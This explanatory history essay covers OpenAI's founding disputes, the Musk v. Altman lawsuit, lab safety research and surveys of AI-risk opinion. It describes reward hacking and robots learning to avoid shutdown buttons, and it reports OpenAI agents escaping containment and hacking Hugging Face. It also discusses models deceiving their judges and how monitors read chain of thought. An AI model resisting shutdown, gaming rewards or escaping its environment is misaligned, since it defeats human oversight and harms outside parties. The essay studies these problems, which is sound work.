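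The founders soon said openly some of what was in this exchange, which critics have treated as proof of a secret plan. In March 2016 Brockman prepared, and Musk approved, an answer for *Wired* saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI also said on an undated web page that it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Altman's assurance to Levy that any of the work would be available to everyone is harder to defend, because he had told Musk in June that they would need to keep discussing what to open-source, and in November he had proposed a rule for withholding dangerous technology.

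Sutskever had a sensible answer to Alexander, but he didn't explain who would decide that AI was getting close. Companies also have other reasons to keep valuable secrets. On the same web page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit". When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld nearly all the details of how it had built the model, citing competition as well as safety.

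### The dispute over an "AGI dictatorship"

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more money. Sutskever wrote to Musk that if computers were too slow, no amount of cleverness would produce AGI. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to create AGI, given the right algorithm. According to Brockman, Musk said that a nonprofit had definitely been right at the start but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

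They could not agree on who would control the new company. Musk wanted 50 to 60 per cent of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. The board might grow to sixteen members, and his influence would fall to about a quarter. Brockman and Sutskever had already told Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between them and Musk, that their one firm condition was that no single person should have absolute control of AGI.

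On 20 September the two men sent Musk and Altman a long email headed "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Like Musk, they feared that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He had said he didn't want to control AGI in the end, but they told him he had shown in the negotiations how much absolute control mattered to him. Musk thought their ability to leave was protection enough. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. DeepMind's founders had been relying on much the same threat to leave Google.

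Brockman and Sutskever also wrote to Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had failed to press the question of control because they were thinking about the money they might make in two or three years.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would give no more money until they committed to staying. The next day Altman said he was enthusiastic about OpenAI remaining a nonprofit.

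Brockman and Sutskever evidently believed what OpenAI had said about concentrated power, because they risked losing their main donor over it. The founders had started OpenAI so that someone other than Google would build AGI, but less than two years later Brockman and Sutskever weren't sure they could trust either co-chair with it. Like DeepMind's founders, they had trouble finding someone who could safely be in charge, and they had no outside board members to turn to. The five-person board that Altman had sketched in June 2015 might have helped, though it would have included both co-chairs.

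At the end of January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google. Karpathy had suggested attaching it to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research, and Musk called this the only path with any hope. His co-founders refused, and he left the board in February. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, and that without drastic changes he put its chance of mattering at "0%. Not 1%". OpenAI did need that much money, but Tesla was not the only possible source.

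### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. This limit was generous, and a year earlier Altman had been considering 50 times. The limit would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, but the founders thought AGI would make it one.

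The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of board members could own a stake in it. Those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it. Google had never given DeepMind's founders safeguards this strong, at least in any form that outsiders could check.

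In November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

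The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. They explained their decision badly, and a better-prepared board might have won. But OpenAI was worth little without its staff, many of whom expected to sell shares soon and would lose a lot of money if it collapsed. Brockman and Sutskever had argued in 2017 that nobody could restrain the company's leader by threatening to leave. In 2023 the staff threatened to leave in order to bring Altman back, and he returned. A charity's directors will struggle to enforce its mission when its employees, its investors and a popular chief executive all want something else.

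In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation and owns about 26 per cent of it. Microsoft received about 27 per cent.

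OpenAI also abolished the limit on investors' returns. If AGI proved as valuable as the founders expected, most of the profit would have gone to the nonprofit under the 2019 rules. The nonprofit can now expect roughly a quarter, plus some extra shares if the company's value rises steeply. That could still do a lot of good, but it is much less than OpenAI had promised, and the public had no vote on the change.

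### Musk v. Altman

In October 2022 Musk read that OpenAI was worth nearly $20bn and texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch". Altman replied that he agreed it felt bad, but that OpenAI had offered Musk shares and had seen no other way to raise enough money. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued in 2024, and in April 2026 his case reached a federal court in Oakland, California.

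Musk accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss calls verdict a calendar technicality*. The emails were awkward for Musk because he had suggested a company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015 and had sought a majority of the shares in 2017. But supporting one kind of for-profit company didn't mean he agreed to every later version, and OpenAI set up its first one after he had left the board.

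On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, the verdict form required jurors to skip the remaining questions on any claim they found to be too late. They therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it to do so.

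Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On 19 May his lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers for an immediate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Without one, he would normally have to wait to appeal until she had dealt with the rest of the lawsuit. The latest detailed account, from Mondaq, says that she had not granted the request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), published in late November, mentions only his promise. Some headlines suggest that he has already appealed, but The Decoder reported only that he planned to, and the appeal in International Business Times is xAI's, in a separate case about trade secrets.

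The rest of the lawsuit concerns competition more than charity. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft illegally restricted their rivals' access to investors and computing power, and OpenAI accuses Musk of harassment. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge, David Proctor, to look for a settlement, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. If he succeeds, the case may end without a court deciding whether OpenAI kept its 2015 promises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the 2025 restructuring on behalf of the public, but they negotiated conditions and let it go ahead.

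## How the founders' concern became research inside the labs

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI argued for years over who should control AGI, and they also hired people to research how it could be controlled. Founders worried about superintelligence could create research posts that few universities would have funded in 2015, supply the computers and let staff publish their findings. Three papers came out of Google and OpenAI in this way in 2016 and 2017. Legg co-wrote one of them, and he and Sutskever gave detailed comments on another.

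Papers like these could reach researchers who had dismissed the philosophers' warnings, because they posed problems those researchers could work on. Someone who trains neural networks can use a proof or an experiment to find out whether a particular algorithm learns to avoid interruptions, while the broader claim that a superintelligence might resist shutdown is much harder for them to study.

### An off switch that a robot doesn't learn to avoid

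In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and was also affiliated with MIRI, asked which reinforcement learning programs would learn to avoid an off switch. Such programs try out actions and learn which ones earn the most reward.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside. A robot that similarly learned that a red shutdown button reduces its points might disable the button.

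Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. They called a program safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still ends up choosing what would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Some programs already do this. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by adding the reward it brings to the value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the action the program takes next. If someone forces the robot to stop whenever it goes outside, Sarsa learns to value going outside less, while Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa isn't but can be made so with a small change. They also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent related to AIXI, and offered this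 as a counterexample to Bostrom's fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown.

The proofs have serious limits. They describe what a program learns in the long run, and for Q-learning and Sarsa they require a small world where it can keep trying everything. Because constant interruptions might stop the program from exploring, the chance that pressing the button has any effect must start below 100 per cent and rise with time. This makes the button unreliable as an emergency stop early on. A program that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to protect the button, even though it has no reason to attack it. Orseau and Armstrong said they didn't know whether all algorithms could be fixed so easily, and gave the example of policy search, a family of methods that DeepMind and OpenAI would use in their joint paper a year later.

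The question had come from the advocates. Armstrong had proposed an answer in 2015, and he, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had written a paper that year on "corrigibility", their word for an AI system's tendency to help people correct it. MIRI (2016) welcomed the DeepMind paper as a new angle on that problem. Ten years earlier, a paper on the same question would have received little attention, but the BBC, *Newsweek* and others covered this one. A MIRI newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute (2016) republished, listed their stories and called the coverage "often hyperbolic". Pickles announced the collaboration on the University of Oxford's website in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*.

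### Five problems with a cleaning robot

The same month, six researchers restated much of the advocates' concern without relying on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harm that a system does because its designers gave it the wrong goal or trained it carelessly. They imagined an office cleaning robot that could go wrong in five ways:

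- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess (side effects).
- It earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its camera (reward hacking).
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in a socket (unsafe exploration).
- It learns habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

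They surveyed about 170 papers, suggested experiments for others to run, and explained why obvious solutions fail, but ran no experiments of their own. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to the room, but the robot would then try to stop everyone else from changing it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That works better, but suddenly doing nothing can cause a lot of damage if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

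Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom but thought that talk of superintelligence could become "unnecessarily speculative". They politely described the work of his institute and MIRI as more philosophical than their own and not much concerned with modern machine learning. This approach let a researcher who thought Yudkowsky was a crank work on reward hacking without embarrassment. But an engineer whose robot breaks a vase can replace it and try again, so the approach also left out Yudkowsky's fear that people might get only one chance.

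Other researchers took up the five problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and discusses each problem in turn. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls it a commonly cited taxonomy, but tests three of the problems against real cases and looks for what the framework misses. Such citations are good evidence that the vocabulary spread, but weaker evidence that the people using it had come to share Legg's and Altman's fears.

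Outsiders had helped here too. The Future of Life Institute paid for part of Christiano's work. Armstrong had written informally about side effects in 2012, using the term "low impact" agents. Amodei and colleagues thanked Karnofsky, among many others, for discussions.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind, which had been bidding against each other for staff, jointly published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano and Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, and their colleague Tom Brown wrote it with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg at DeepMind. They wanted to train a program to do things that people can recognise but can't easily describe in code.

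A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learned to guess these choices. The program then practised for far longer than anyone could have watched it, trying to get high scores from the predictor. Meanwhile the person judged new clips to keep the predictor up to date.

If the predictor gives clips A and B total scores of R(A) and R(B), it estimates the chance that a person will prefer A as

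e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

When A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A scores one point more than B, and to 95 per cent if A scores three points more. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the predictor until its estimates fit the choices people made, allowing for a 10 per cent chance that they answered at random.

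Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the task's true score. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The program beat ordinary training at Enduro, a driving game, but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because the short clips confused the people judging them.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips in less than an hour, from 900 comparisons between clips. Christiano and colleagues made these comparisons themselves, so a stranger might have taken longer to teach it. But on the standard tasks, contractors who had read only a sentence or two about each one provided most of the feedback. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36.

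The program also engaged in reward hacking, on a small and harmless scale. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the beginning, the predictor learned only part of what people wanted, and the program exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, by keeping the same rally going for ever.

Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom and Russell for the worry that an AI system's goals might differ from ours. In 2011 Legg had wanted something more concrete than abstract analysis, and he could now point to a working method. Other researchers soon adopted it. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for this kind of learning, uses the same formula. The method works only as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad, which is easy for a backflip but much harder for a hundred thousand lines of code.

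### Open Philanthropy buys a seat on the board

In 2011 Karnofsky had doubted that the Singularity Institute could do anything about dangerous AI. By 2017 he ran Open Philanthropy, which was funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, one of the billionaires Altman had once proposed as a governor of OpenAI. In March of that year Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30m over three years, close to Musk's $38m. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its work on safety and governance with one other director.

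OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy first, asking about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the research it funded. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. It also hoped that involvement with a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and help people build careers in it.

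With this grant, a funder from the advocates' side bet heavily that builders would matter more than advocates. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75m to MIRI that October, an eighth as much, also over three years.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI gained more from the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk than from the money. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was therefore hardly a disinterested director, though in 2017 almost everyone who worked on AI safety knew everyone else.

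OpenAI had already agreed to take Karnofsky as an outside director when its founders quarreled that September over who should control AGI, which slightly changes how the quarrel looks. Open Philanthropy said it would check whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders can't easily tell, because board discussions are private. Karnofsky may have kept safety on the agenda in years when nobody else would have, or OpenAI might have done the same research without him.

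### From backflips to ChatGPT

After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions. OpenAI used human feedback to deal with this. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts. A reward predictor learned from the rankings, and further training pushed the model towards answers that people would rank highly. In tests OpenAI reported in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

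A technique that safety researchers had developed, partly out of fear of superintelligence, helped turn an awkward research model into a product anyone could use. It also made the models safer in ordinary ways. Goldman (2024) notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the best ways to stop them from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people working on AGI safety. But the technique also gave OpenAI a business, and the competition that followed left safety researchers with less time. A model that learns to please its judges may also learn to sound right when it is wrong, much as the Pong program learned to avoid losing.

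### Safety researchers leave to start Anthropic

Dario Amodei became OpenAI's head of research but left at the end of 2020, at about the same time as his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They announced Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later said he thought it was more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's. Karnofsky, who had by then married Daniela, left OpenAI's board in 2021.

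Of the ten people who wrote *Concrete Problems* or the paper on human preferences, five went to Anthropic. Amodei, Olah and Brown helped found it, and Leike and Schulman joined in 2024. The research continued, but OpenAI lost many of the people who had turned its founders' concern into work that engineers could use.

Besides doing safety research, Anthropic trained large models and sold access to them, on the theory that a careful company could do more good at the front of the field than behind it. Altman had said something similar about Google in 2015. Anyone who thought OpenAI's founders had been wrong to start a second laboratory had the same reasons to object to Anthropic, the third.

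### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI made its most ambitious attempt to study the original problem. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, and Sutskever. It acknowledged that human feedback wouldn't be enough for a superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. The team gave itself four years and planned to build an AI system about as good at safety research as a person, run it on a huge scale, and use it to help make more capable successors safe. To check their methods, the researchers would train some models to behave badly and see whether their tests caught them.

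OpenAI promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over those four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because if OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1 per cent of what it had in 2027. Still, the promised amount was far more than any safety team had received before.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to the promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the amount, so the team might have got 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage grew worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November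 2023 and stopped coming to work, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. Sutskever and Leike resigned the following May. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company explained that it was integrating the work more deeply with the rest of its research.

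That explanation has some support. Altman and Brockman argued for rigorous tests of the models OpenAI was building rather than theories about future ones, and *Concrete Problems* had made a similar case in 2016. But a separate team with its own budget can work on a problem that won't affect next month's product. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought the others had individually given up. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

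### Safety research in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind's equivalent team grew while OpenAI's shrank. In 2024 it had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who was counted, and had grown by more than a third in each of two years. The team published its overall plan in 2025. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe it as Google DeepMind's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. They write that "we are now fully in the midgame" and that the team focuses more on getting its methods into Google's products.

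Shah and Farquhar also think their team's work at DeepMind moved the field away from blanket distrust of "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Many researchers had come to doubt that this text reflects what the model is doing. If it does, a supervisor who reads it may notice a harmful plan in time to stop it.

OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety, was leaving, and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. The same summer, OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without constant supervision, escaped their contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some of its training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about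 20% compute overhead*, gives a rare figure for how much compute safety takes. Its similarity to the promise of 2023 is a coincidence, because monitoring covers the models OpenAI already has, while the Superalignment team had wanted the chips for research on how to control much stronger ones.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company cited a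 "significant breach of trust" and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The published evidence is not enough for outsiders to tell who is right. In either case, researchers who are afraid to talk to outside testers will be less useful.

Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that David Robinson, whom it calls OpenAI's head of safety, also left that autumn. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that he left partly because of the company's culture, and that new science was needed before anyone built systems far more advanced than current ones.

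In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general's office, which had let the company restructure a year earlier, accused it of putting growth ahead of safety and cited 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. The same week, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, with access to unfinished models, source code and training data where an assessment needs them. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from sealed test environments during research to monitoring once staff begin to use it.

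METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, so some of the people now checking OpenAI's work come from the same circle as its founders. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if a model did so.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they get less access than employees, although Altman had pledged in September to give outsiders the same access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

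## What persuaded AI researchers, governments and the public

AI developers can get people to take AI risk seriously by warning about it, as Hassabis did over lunch at SpaceX. Unlike advocates, they can also build something so capable that other people's warnings start to sound plausible, which works even if the developers aren't worried themselves.

The effects of impressive new systems and famous warnings are hard to separate, because from 2014 onwards the two often appeared within weeks of each other. Surveys help a little, because we know when they were taken. For governments, the best evidence is what ministers and officials said and did.

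### AI researchers

AI researchers weren't always as dismissive as Horvitz and Selman's panel was in 2009. In about 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half thought the risk negligible, but most of the others called it substantial. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports this result and another from a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006. There, 41 per cent of 123 people said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years, so most of them had little reason to worry about superintelligence.

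For their own poll in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, they gave an 18 per cent chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 per cent among people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, but 8 per cent among the most cited authors in AI and 6 per cent among members of a Greek AI association.

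This survey is the closest thing to a measure of researchers' opinion before 2014, but it is a poor one. The two more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise, so they were hardly typical of researchers. Only about 55 people from the other two groups replied.

Researchers' public attitude changed noticeably in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico. Hassabis, Legg, Musk, Bostrom and Russell attended. Afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. The letter set out a goal that was hard to object to: "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Hinton, Bengio and the DeepMind founders signed it, as did Horvitz and Selman, whose panel had six years earlier suggested reassuring the public. Within days Musk gave the institute $10m for research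 grants.

Advocates organised the meeting, an AI builder paid for the research, and established scientists made it respectable. But the letter did not mention extinction, so researchers could sign it because they were worried about unreliable driverless cars, and many probably did.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group that MIRI hosted in its early years, has surveyed AI researchers four times. She invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, so her surveys depend much less on the advocates' acquaintances than the 2012–13 poll did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the third survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, summarises the fourth, which went out in December 2024 but appeared only in September 2026.

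| Survey | Replies analysed | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Want more priority for safety research | Year with an even chance of machines beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 48% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

In 2016 Grace asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Later surveys also asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include a future in which people survive as powerless dependants of machines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reproduces the 2016 answers, including the 12 per cent who wanted less priority for research on AI's risks.

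The apparent doubling of the median in 2024 may exaggerate the change. People asked for such a number tend to pick 1, 5, 10 or 20, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, according to DailyAI. In 2024, 51 per cent did. The average answer to the main question was 16.2 per cent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and rose only to 18.3 per cent in 2024.

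Respondents also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that in the latest survey a quarter of them put the danger at 1 per cent or less and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a little harsh, since most respondents would presumably consider even a 1 per cent risk too high, as they would if an aircraft had that chance of crashing.

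The clearest change is in the share of surveyed AI researchers who want safety research to have more priority, which rose from 48 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022. Grace finished the 2022 survey that August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't explain the rise. Safety research at the labs, Russell's advocacy, and scandals unrelated to superintelligence, such as biased face-recognition software, may each have contributed. Grace defines safety research broadly, as work mainly meant to reduce AI's risks, so somebody worried only about deepfakes could reasonably want more of it.

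ChatGPT probably led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner. In Grace's next survey, conducted in October 2023, fourteen months after the previous one, the expected date was twelve years earlier. But the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 per cent, even though Hinton and the heads of the main labs had all publicly warned of the danger between the two surveys. Researchers apparently came to expect powerful AI sooner without coming to see it as more dangerous.

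Some critics don't trust the surveys at all. Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply, and those who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time answering questions about it. One commenter in an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought the 15 per cent response rate did little to weaken the main conclusions, but said anyone who disagreed shouldn't cite the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a different objection, that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. Grace replies to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her best defence is that she asked about extinction in several ways and got similar answers.

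A team at University College London avoided the problem by not mentioning extinction. Its paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the survey asked, "What worries you most about AI?", and let people answer in their own words. According to Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk. This doesn't contradict Grace's results, because someone can think extinction is quite possible and still worry more about something else. But it shows that most researchers who give extinction a 5 or 10 per cent chance aren't thinking about it much. Even in Grace's latest survey, 83 per cent were very concerned about false information such as deepfakes, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly chosen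 goals.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments therefore probably reached them in simplified form, through colleagues and newspapers.

None of these surveys can show whether builders or advocates changed researchers' minds. Grace's first survey began in May 2016, after Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico letter, the founding of OpenAI and AlphaGo's victory, so the series would have missed any change in opinion in 2014 and 2015. The small technical groups in the 2012–13 poll gave averages of 6 and 8 per cent, and a decade later the average was at least twice as high, but the comparison is weak because those groups had only 55 people, who answered a different question. The field also grew so fast that newcomers with different opinions may have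 shifted the results even if nobody changed their mind.

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. He had been struck by a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, because many copies of a program can share what each one learns.

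Hinton had signed the Puerto Rico letter, so he had known about the advocates' concern for at least eight years. He treated it as urgent only after he saw what the new systems could do. This is the best example of an AI developer's product persuading someone whom arguments alone had not persuaded. But Hinton saw danger in a program that explained jokes partly because advocates had spent two decades describing what might come after it.

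### Governments

By October 2016 the advocates had a bestselling book, thousands of signatures and the support of some of the world's best-known scientists. That month the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI. Its officials had considered superintelligence but still decided that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

AlphaGo had a quicker effect on governments, though not one that safety advocates wanted. Within days of its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, South Korea announced that it would spend about $860m on AI research. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials who had watched AlphaGo win concluded that their countries needed more AI. Legg had feared in 2011 that governments would start an arms race once they took the subject seriously, and DeepMind's work on AlphaGo probably helped to start one.

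Governments first took loss of control seriously in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Bengio, Russell and Musk, who had registered his own AI company that month. Altman and Hassabis did not sign, and no major laboratory announced a pause.

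Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted the line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence from Altman's 2015 essay. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sitting beside him, pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

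Altman's warning to the senators was much vaguer than what he had written before he was well known in Washington, but his proposals were bolder. He wanted a new agency to license the most powerful models, and he wanted models tested for the ability to copy themselves and escape. Congress never created the agency. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous.

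A week after the 2023 hearing, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei at Downing Street. Their joint statement included "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. An advocate would have had great difficulty getting that meeting, but Sunak wanted to see the three men because they ran the companies whose products were getting so much attention.

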